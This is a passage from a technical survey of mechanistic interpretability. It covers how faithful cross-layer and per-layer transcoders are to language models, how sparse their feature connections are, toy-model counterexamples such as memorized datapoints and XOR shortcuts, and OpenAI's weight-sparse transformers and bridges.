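
Engels and colleagues found that the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder each raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the remainder is not just harmless noise.

Errors may do less damage in MLP outputs, which transcoders replace, than in the residual stream. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features and found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. A residual-stream SAE has to reproduce everything that earlier layers have written, whereas an MLP output is only one contribution to the stream. Gurnee's figures are for the residual stream, so they probably overstate the harm from a CLT's error in any one layer. In a full replacement model, though, these errors build up from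 layer to layer.

The closest 2026 evidence on transcoders comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who found that some additions to their neuron-based replacements reduced the reconstruction error without bringing the predictions closer to the original model's. They conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Some of what transcoders miss may also be irrelevant, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not sort transcoder errors by the four sources.

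### An obfuscated request

A CLT can also do much worse on a particular prompt than it does on average. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malicious software in which the user had scrambled the spelling and capital letters. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but the researchers could not trace what activated them, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

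The graph therefore doesn't show whether the model worked out what the words meant or refused because scrambled text looked suspicious in itself.

Ameisen and colleagues find the failure unsurprising because the prompt is far from typical text. That explains why the CLT did badly, but the underlying model still recognized a reason to refuse. If the CLT had learned the model's general steps for reading text, one might expect them to work here too. On the imitation view, the CLT had instead learned shortcuts that reproduce the model's MLP outputs only on familiar text.

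A supporter of partial recovery can reply that scrambled text needs features for unusual spellings and word fragments. The underlying model may have learned these from its much larger training set, while the CLT's training data contained too few examples. Scrambled text might also activate more features at once than the CLT's sparsity allows, or make features interfere with each other in unusual ways.

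SAEs have a similar problem with more ordinary inputs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* found that SAEs trained on web text missed structure in computer code. The clearest cases involved features that respond to formatting in web text and to blank space in code. Code is ordinary input for a language model, so some failures on unusual inputs probably come from the dictionary's training text rather than from anything strange in the model's computation.

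Researchers could test these explanations by training a CLT on text scrambled in one way and tracing prompts scrambled in another. If the problem was only that the CLT lacked some general features for damaged spelling, this training should reduce the error on both kinds of text. If the error decreased only on the kind used in training, the new units would look more like special cases. Widening the dictionary without changing the training text would be a weaker test, because the features needed for scrambled words would still be almost absent from the data.

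## Whether the replacement computes in the same way as the model

On the imitation view, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) might not compute its outputs by the same steps as the underlying model. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the two use the same steps.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal and preliminary note, traces the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to transcoders. If an SAE's features are clear and add up to the state, they won't mislead anyone about what the state contains. A transcoder replaces a computation, and it can have clear features and low error while computing the layer's output differently from the layer itself.

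Olah argues that a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because the transcoder has to match the MLP output at every layer and has a single nonlinear step to do so. He compares this to two programs that sort a list. They may use different algorithms, but if their memory contents also match after every step, they are probably using the same one.

A transcoder can still compute a single layer's output differently from the model, and a CLT can also skip steps between layers. Researchers have built a small example of each failure.

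### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's underlying model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two ReLU neurons for each number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The model's output for each input number does not depend on the other input numbers. Most entries in the training data are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data with the tanh penalty learned almost exactly the model's own neurons.

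Olah then changed the data so that 5% of the inputs were the same point *p*, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The underlying model stayed the same and has no special treatment for *p*. But the transcoder learned an additional "datapoint feature", which detects *p* and writes *p*:

contribution to the output = p · ReLU(s(p · x) − b)

The constants *s* and *b* set the feature's scale and threshold. On *p*, the dot product *p* · *x* is 3, so if *s* = 1 and *b* = 2, the activation is 1 and the feature writes (1, 1, 1), the correct answer. If only one of the three numbers is active, the dot product is at most 1 and the feature stays inactive. The transcoder's features for the three separate numbers also shifted, so they were no longer active on *p*.

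The model needs three active neurons for *p*, whereas the transcoder needs only one active feature, which incurs about a third of the sparsity penalty that three would. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that memorization depended on their product. Without repetition or a sparsity penalty, memorizing gives the transcoder no advantage in training.

The two mechanisms give the same output on *p*. But if the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the model returns (0.9, 1, 1), while the datapoint feature on its own writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

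### Matching the Jacobian

This difference shows in the Jacobian, the matrix of how each output responds to a small change in each input. For the first three numbers, the model's Jacobian at *p* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The datapoint feature's Jacobian, with *s* = 1, has ones in all nine entries.

Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's loss:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

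The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries of the two Jacobians. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. No choice of *s* and *b* would bring it to zero, because the rows of a single feature's Jacobian are always multiples of one another. Computing the whole matrix for a large layer would take a lot of compute, so Olah compares the two Jacobians' effects on random vectors, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant.

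With the Jacobian penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the three numbers stayed slightly distorted. Training can also lower this penalty in unhelpful ways. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias changes the Jacobian a lot but is barely active, so it adds little to a sparsity penalty proportional to activation. The tanh sparsity penalty reduces this problem because it comes closer to counting active features.

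For a real model, Olah does not want a perfect match, because superposition should blur the Jacobian. Each active neuron adds a matrix to it, formed from the neuron's input and output weights. Suppose that one feature is active and spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. Olah expects one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the rest. (A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.)

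Suppose, for example, that each of the ten neurons reads the sum of two directions of length 1, one shared by all ten and one of its own, and writes a similar sum. If all these directions are perpendicular, the singular values are 11 for the shared feature and 1 for each of the other nine. The larger sparse network would replace the ten neurons with one, leaving only the large singular value. Its Jacobian would correctly omit 9/130, or about 7%, of the sum of squared singular values.

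Even an exact copy of the larger sparse network would have some reconstruction error, and its Jacobians would not be identical to the model's. A supporter of partial recovery can explain a poor match this way, but should still expect a good transcoder to get the large singular values of the Jacobian right.

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP layers in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The correlation between them appeared to fall as the transcoders grew. The paper also tested a replacement whose units each multiply the layer's input by a whole matrix when active, instead of writing a fixed vector. At the same sparsity, this replacement's Jacobians matched the model's substantially better, and the match was more stable as the replacement grew.

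Part of this advantage comes from the design. If a transcoder has 50 active features, its Jacobian can have at most 50 nonzero singular values, while a single matrix unit can contribute hundreds. The matrix units may therefore be better at reproducing the small singular values too, which the larger sparse network should not have. But the blur belongs to the underlying model and doesn't depend on the transcoder's width, so it doesn't explain why wider transcoders did worse. (In their own Jacobian tests, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders matched mainly through features resembling single neurons.)

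### A skipped step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built an example of the failure that only CLTs can have. Their underlying model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. They set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

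e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and if *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. All four are otherwise 0. Their sum reaches 2 only if both pairs differ, and *i* is 1 only in that case.

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
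| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so nothing interferes with anything else.

A CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed both layers perfectly, but only eight of its features were ever active, all in the first layer. Four of them each respond to one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the correct values for both layers at once. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values.

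A graph from this CLT would show *i* computed directly from the inputs. The model computes *i* from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and it can no longer compute the answer if the second layer has no access to those values. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same model did recover this second step. Their second-layer features took input only from the four intermediate values and were active only when the expression was true.

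### Why sparsity rewards the shortcut

On an input that makes the expression true, the model has three active neurons, two in the first layer and one in the second, while the CLT needs one feature. Lange and colleagues argue that the same incentive exists in language models, because once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds almost no penalty.

A TopK transcoder limits the number of active features, so a feature's additional decoder vectors don't count toward the limit. Under the tanh penalty, they add little. Suppose a feature writes vectors of equal length to four layers, and the penalty for writing to just one would be λ times tanh 1, or 0.76λ. The four vectors joined together are twice as long as one, so the feature's penalty is λ times tanh 2, or 0.96λ. Four separate features, one per layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05λ.

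A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. A CLT can still take shortcuts, because the penalty applies only to active features and a CLT can have millions of inactive ones. These shortcuts are limited by the number of different cases the CLT has to cover. A lookup table for sixteen inputs is easy to build, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may not be feasible for the inputs of a real language model.

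They suggest changing the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. One reader replied that a similar change, in CLTs for the open model Qwen 3, had made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. A likely reason is that tanh never exceeds 1. In the example above, the penalty would rise only from 0.96λ to almost exactly λ, and four separate features would still be penalized three times as much.

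Limiting how many layers each feature can write to may work better. If features in an 80-layer model could write to only five layers each, the CLT would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. It could no longer jump from the beginning of a computation to the end, but it could still skip steps within those five layers. Lange and colleagues had not systematically tested any of these remedies.

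### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible shortcut in their own graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the PLT graph, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph collapses the "Copenhagen" features into the first layer and doesn't show this reinforcement. They write that the CLT is unfaithful here if the reinforcement also happens in the underlying model.

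The same merging shortens the paths in CLT graphs, which makes the graphs easier to read. It also avoids long chains of copies, which can't be traced if the PLTs lack the feature for one link. Merging loses little if later layers only amplify "Copenhagen", but it misrepresents the model's computation if "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" sustain each other.

Lange and colleagues propose telling the two cases apart by blocking a later layer from reading what an earlier layer wrote. The model's behaviour should persist if both layers only contribute to the same feature, but break if the later layer uses the earlier result to compute something new.

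For language models, their evidence is less direct. They trained CLTs and PLTs for GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. They also compared a CLT and a set of PLTs that other researchers had trained for Gemma 2 2B. Over several dozen prompts, almost all of the CLT's direct contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas the PLTs' contribution grew steadily with depth.

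Shortcuts would produce both results. But a faithful CLT should also have more features in early layers, because information that appears early and persists needs only one feature, in the layer where it first appears. The layer counts alone can't show how much of the imbalance comes from shortcuts.

### The licence text

Lange and colleagues also traced how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage from the MIT licence, a standard software licence that the model has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that the prediction relies on general knowledge of grammar together with a smaller amount of memorization.

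The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers. Those early features respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The graph has no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had simply memorized the passage.

To check that the verb features were general, the researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Pushing the features in the negative direction changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence, where it produced words such as "publishing".

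The intervention shows that these directions affect verb forms in Gemma, but it is weaker evidence that Gemma uses them to complete the MIT licence. The features are in late layers and directly promote present-tense verbs, so subtracting them would tend to lower "sell" even if Gemma had computed the word another way. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about this passage and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the PLTs. At least one of the two graphs must be misleading, but nobody can tell which without knowing the mechanism Gemma actually uses.

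### Does an unfaithful circuit matter?

Online commenters on the study disagreed about how much its toy model proves. One asked for inputs on which the CLT and the model give different outputs, since the important part of faithfulness is that a replacement predicts correctly in new situations. The toy CLT might well fail on values other than 1 and −1.

Lange agreed that this would be a useful test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same answer on every new input but compute it differently. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

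These positions are closer than they look, because "new inputs" can include changes made inside the network. If someone removes the value *e* while the toy model processes 1, −1, 1, −1, the output drops from 1 to 0. The CLT predicts that the output stays at 1, because the feature that wrote *i* has already read the original inputs. The two multiplication programs would also respond differently if someone altered an intermediate sum. For safety work, the reader's standard may be enough if the predictions cover these interventions as well as ordinary text.

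Another reader asked whether it matters that the CLT used one layer, since a single layer can compute the whole function. Lange replied that the model takes two steps, so no one-layer account of it could be faithful, and that a CLT should show researchers how the model solved the task. Another objection was that the licence example shows only that one CLT missed one feature. Lange answered that the loss rewards such omissions. This answer is persuasive about what the loss rewards, but it doesn't establish how often CLTs omit steps in practice.

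### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness by making the same change in the local replacement model and the underlying model, then comparing the responses. They froze attention patterns in both. For each change, they added a random direction to the residual stream at one token, added the direction that a feature reads, or altered a feature further upstream.

One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalized error of about 0.4. If this is the squared error divided by the squared length of the true response, most of it comes from the difference in direction, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even with the best scaling.

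This is much larger than the reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest CLT of the same 18-layer model. The tests differ in several ways, but one would expect such a gap if the network had learned what a layer outputs better than how the layer computes it.

The mismatch grew with depth. The directions of the responses diverged gradually, while their sizes could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators caused much of the error in size. When a change makes the residual stream vector longer, the underlying model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old one. Larger dictionaries had slightly less accurate directions and worse errors in size.

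PLTs had about the same cosine similarity as CLTs. Their normalized error was lower one layer after the change, which is where a CLT that skips steps should do worse. Over several layers, however, the error grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs than in CLTs. Shortcuts may therefore explain part of the CLTs' unfaithfulness, but PLTs are also far from faithful, even though they can't take the same shortcuts.

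Ameisen and colleagues also tested individual links. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, averaged 0.72.

The correlation of 0.72 makes the graphs look more reliable than the other test does, but this test is easier to pass. As in the Dallas experiments, the intervention held some of the MLP outputs fixed, so the direct effects within those layers were bound to agree with the graph. The comparison also ignored signs, so a graph's score would not drop if it showed one feature exciting another that it actually inhibited. The correlation supports using graphs to choose which features to test, but it is weaker evidence that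 the model takes the steps they show.

### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Researchers can also check a CLT against a mechanism that others have already worked out. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that lower the probability of years before the starting year and raise the probability of later ones.

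Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the analysis with a CLT of about 590,000 features. It selected influential features on the prompt with 1711, then measured how each feature's effect on the answer varied as the starting year changed.

Some of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. One of them promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. Others were very narrow, with one affecting the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. The CLT also contained features with no clear counterpart in the earlier study, such as one that promoted even numbers after odd starting years.

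The narrow features, which look like entries in a lookup table, don't prove that the CLT uses a different mechanism from the model. If superposition is real, a neuron that handles many starting years might combine several narrower features, and the CLT could have separated them. Goodfire's researchers chose their features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many prompts. They also judged each feature by its direct effect on the output, although CLT features also affect the output through later features. Some features responded to a wider range of numbers in ordinary text than this measure suggested.

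### What unfaithfulness counts against

In the absolute-value and XOR examples, the underlying model is already a sparse network with a separate neuron for each step, but the transcoders learned a different computation. These failures count against the way researchers search for a larger sparse network, using a loss that rewards accurate outputs and few active features but not matching the model's steps. They can't be evidence that no such network exists, because in these examples the right one did.

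Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found something similar in a model of real language. They trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and at most eight of them active on each token. They trained a transcoder of the same width and sparsity on the middle layer, so copying the layer's neurons would have been an almost perfect solution.

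The transcoder's error was only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the most similar one in the transcoder was 0.709. An SAE trained on the same outputs did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465.

The average doesn't show how many neurons the transcoder recovered. With this many vectors in 256 dimensions, random directions would reach a similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder could have recovered about 60% of the neurons exactly and the rest no better than chance, or nearly all of them roughly. Either way, an error of 1% did not mean that it had recovered the network that produced the data.

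Some findings may be evidence against the larger network itself. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report that transcoders split addition into features for many small facts, such as that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do the arithmetic. If so, a list of sparse features poorly describes how the model adds, and better training won't fix that.

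Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity, and a long list of addition facts could fail on simplicity alone. It might respond to every change just as the model does and still be a clumsy way of writing down the same function. The list would count against the larger network only if it kept responding wrongly even after researchers trained transcoders to match the model's responses. Lindsey and colleagues' matrix units match the model's Jacobian better than transcoders do, which is some evidence that this would happen, but it doesn't show that transcoders trained with a Jacobian penalty would fail.

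Korznikov and colleagues also made a network that could test the search more fairly. They trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer, which has 8,192. The dense layer reproduced the sparse layer's outputs with an error of 7.8%, and its neurons became polysemantic, each drawing 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. It is therefore a noisy, compressed copy of a larger sparse network whose neurons are all known. Researchers could train transcoders on the dense layer, with and without a Jacobian penalty, and count how many of the original neurons each transcoder recovers.

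## Whether the connections between features are sparse

Even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that followed the underlying model's steps exactly could have too many connections between its features for anyone to read. Training does nothing to keep connections few, because the sparsity penalty applies only to active features.

Attribution graphs can make the connections between features look sparser than they are. If 88 features are active on a token, a feature there can receive input from at most 87 others at the same position. On the next token, its input may come from a different set. Over millions of tokens, it could receive input from almost every feature in the earlier layers, although each graph shows only a few connections. Drori (2025) warns in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* that features found by ordinary training usually depend slightly on a long tail of earlier ones,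 and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

### Virtual weights

To describe connections across all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues calculate a virtual weight for each pair of features. For a feature *s* in layer *k* and a feature *t* in a later layer *m*, it is

Vₛₜ = eₜ · (dₛ(k) + dₛ(k+1) + … + dₛ(m−1))

As in the formula for attribution edges, *eₜ* is the direction that *t* reads and *dₛ*(ℓ) is what *s* writes at layer ℓ. The virtual weight includes only the direct route through the residual stream, because the strength of routes through attention depends on the prompt.

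A virtual weight is zero only if the two vectors are exactly perpendicular, which almost never happens when millions of features share one residual stream. In 2,048 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. If a feature had no real connection to any of a million earlier features, about 12,000 of its virtual weights would still exceed 0.05 by chance, and the largest would be about 0.11. A real connection with a weight of 0.05 could not be distinguished from these by its weight alone.

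Many of these connections never matter because the two features they join are never active on the same text, but the weights alone don't show which ones. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Some of its largest virtual weights make sense, connecting it to a similar feature and to one for Ultimate frisbee. Many of the other large weights connect it to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear link to games.

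### Weighting connections by joint activity

Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust each virtual weight by how active the two features are together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

*E* stands for an average over many tokens, and *aₛ* and *aₜ* are the activations. The fraction is the average activation of *s*, with each token weighted by the activation of *t*, so tokens where *t* is inactive don't count. Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA kept the two sensible ones and filtered out many connections to unrelated concepts.

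An invented example shows what the adjustment does. Suppose the target feature always has an activation of 1 when it is active:

| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Its average activation while the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Related, active half the time with strength 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Strongly active on almost all text | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 |
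| Inhibitor that always switches the target off | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated feature drops out, as it should, but the feature that is active almost everywhere now ranks first despite its tiny weight. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, so TWERA changes which connections look important as well as removing noise. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which is otherwise favourable to transcoders, argues that TWERA is an unreliable way to read the weights because its results depend on the dataset used to measure joint activity.

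TWERA also handles inhibition badly. In the table, the inhibitor has the largest weight and a real effect, but it gets the same score as the unrelated feature because it is never active alongside its target.

TWERA also cannot settle whether connections are sparse. If two features are independent and each is active on one token in 100,000, they are active together on one token in 10 billion. Most pairs of rare features would therefore have a TWERA near zero even if their virtual weights were large and random.

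### Connections in addition

A simpler way to avoid irrelevant connections is to study only features that are active on one kind of task. Ameisen and colleagues used 10,000 addition prompts, each with two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. For the 18-layer model, they published a map of the virtual weights among 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition.

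Most connections in this map are readable without TWERA. Features that detect one of the two numbers connect to features for small addition facts, which promote the matching sums. The map is a more general version of the graph the researchers had found for a single problem, 36 + 59.

This is the best evidence from CLTs that fixed connections can be meaningful, but addition is a favourable case. With 2,931 earlier features instead of a million, only about 35 weights would exceed 0.05 by chance in the calculation above. Researchers can also plot a feature's activity for every pair of numbers, which makes its role much easier to identify than it would be for ordinary text. The map also omits any connections these features have to the rest of the network, so it can't show that they have few connections overall.

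### Interference weights

We should expect dense virtual weights even if the larger network had sparse connections. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why by reinterpreting the toy model of superposition. Each output of that model should depend only on the input feature with the same number, so a larger network for five features needs only five connections. When the small network arranges the five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, the matrix *WᵀW* has 25 nonzero entries. Five are the intended connections, and the other 20, which the paper calls interference weights, arise because the small network has fewer dimensions than features.

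An interference weight can be defined as either the difference between a weight in the small network and its ideal value in the larger one, or a weight that does nothing to reduce the model's loss. Researchers can test whether a weight meets the second definition without knowing the larger network.

In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, trained to imitate a sparse set of connections, interference weights and real weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not cleanly separate them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns which weights matter. On a toy model of this kind, removing the weights that the method ranked lowest brought the loss below that of the complete model, so some interference weights increase the loss.

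Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits across all inputs. Supporters of partial recovery can also use these weights to explain any number of dense connections. To test that explanation, researchers have to remove the interference weights and see whether a sparse network remains.

### What remains in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) replaced the MLP layer of a one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter transformer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

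The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is a clear case of interference. It promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

The researchers estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions and removed the weights with the least effect. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, the usual unit of prediction loss, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the whole model improves on random guessing by 4.94 nats. The model performed much worse with only 1% of the weights left, which is roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

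They also measured the helpfulness of 7,765 sampled weights, defined as how much the loss rises when that weight alone is removed. About 48% had a positive average. That figure alone is weak evidence of density, since weights with no real effect would also come out positive about half the time. But tens of percent were helpful even when the researchers counted only statistically clear cases. They conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis", meaning when described with these particular features.

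The benefit is much more concentrated than one would expect from the count. The most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, although reaching 99% takes 13.6% of weights. Keeping only the top 2.4% would still leave about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These totals also don't account for how weights interact when many are removed together.

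This counts against the idea that a standard transcoder plus a filter will uncover a sparse network. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would give sparser connections, and note that some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic. For example, if the model treats many tokens alike because they are all French, one "French" unit could replace thousands of separate connections. The experiment also can't test connections between features in different layers, which matter most in a CLT, because the model has only one layer.

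### Training transcoders with few connections

Researchers can also train for sparse connections instead of filtering connections afterwards. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an MLP layer's input and another on its output. A penalty on the Jacobian between them encourages each input feature to affect only a few output features.

Drori applied the idea to a whole network, combining CLTs for the MLP layers with SAEs for attention. Training sets each virtual weight to on or off, and a penalty favours switching weights off. Whether two features are connected doesn't depend on the input. The replacement model takes only attention patterns and normalization factors from the underlying model.

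Drori tested this on Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but stayed high even with every connection switched on, because errors accumulated across layers. Many features were also dead, as in ordinary transcoders trained for comparison. In the version Drori inspected, a typical feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many features and connections made sense, but Drori doubted that they were more informative than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs. Drori expected clear benefits only below about 20 connections per feature.

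Some of the extra connections came from splitting concepts too finely. A feature that depends on whether the text mentions an animal may need separate connections to features for "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds more, when one connection to an "animal" feature would do. So the number of connections depends on the choice of features as well as on the model. A wider CLT can have rarer, more specific features, and therefore more connections.

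Measured sparsity also depends on how connections are counted. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for connections between SAE features, points out that adding inactive features lowers the share of possible connections in use without simplifying anything. Counting the number of connections instead can favour a small dictionary that uses almost all of its possible connections.

Drori considers the results too preliminary to change anyone's mind, but says that if the approach can't be made to work, the intuition that features depend on only a few others may need revising. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports a related trade-off, in which stronger penalties on interactions between features inside MLP layers made the overall reconstruction less accurate. Any added penalty can be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat, so this is only weak evidence that the model's real connections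 are dense.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also start from the superposition hypothesis, but they take the opposite approach and train sparse networks from scratch. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

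The circuit for each task was found by searching for the smallest set of units that could perform it while every other unit was fixed at its average value. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model with the same prediction loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit therefore explains why the model attends to the opening mark, which a CLT with frozen attention can't explain.

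The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network. Other circuits have more connections. The one that counts nested brackets has six main channels with 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this second circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

Still, the bracket circuit led to a successful prediction. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. Both the complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this error. The dense models may use a similar mechanism, but they could also fail on long lists for other reasons.

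### How far to trust the small circuits

The search for small circuits can find mechanisms the model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's.

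In another test, the complete model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when two names in a sentence had the same gender. Many of the circuits extracted from it almost never did, because they had been selected using only names of opposite genders. Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. (Drori removed units by setting them to zero, which may be less faithful than fixing them at their averages as Gao and colleagues did.)

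The total number of connections is more reliable, since it comes from the model's weights. But having few connections does not make each one understandable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model describe when each of a sample of nonzero MLP weights matters. They checked each description on new text by switching the weight on only where the description applied. For OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the weights passed. In a matched pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but most still have no short description that passes this test.

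Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

### Bridges to a dense model

Training a sparse model on its own shows that some sparse network can do a task, but not that an existing dense model is simulating that network. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models together with "bridges" to a dense model they had already trained.

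A bridge before each attention and MLP layer has an encoder that converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts it back. Training combines ordinary next-token prediction with a penalty for errors in these conversions. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. A four-layer model has eight places to switch, which gives 256 ways to mix the two models, but the hybrid runs in training switch only once.

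Gao and colleagues report two tests on a four-layer dense model. In the first, they changed a channel for quotation marks in the sparse model from its value for double quotes to its value for single quotes, and used the bridge to convert this into a change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that helps distinguish "while True", which needs a colon, from "return True", which doesn't. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

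In principle, a bridged sparse model would be better evidence than a CLT for a larger sparse network. Its connections are sparse by construction, it computes its own attention patterns, and it runs without error nodes. The bridges also tie it to the dense model at every layer, so it is less free than a CLT to skip steps.

The sparse model is still trained to match the original model, so within a layer it could reach the same result by a different computation. The bridges are themselves SAEs, and some of the separation of features may happen in them. The sparse models are also only thousands of units wide, whereas SAEs often have millions of features. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider models might remove some of the remaining polysemantic units.

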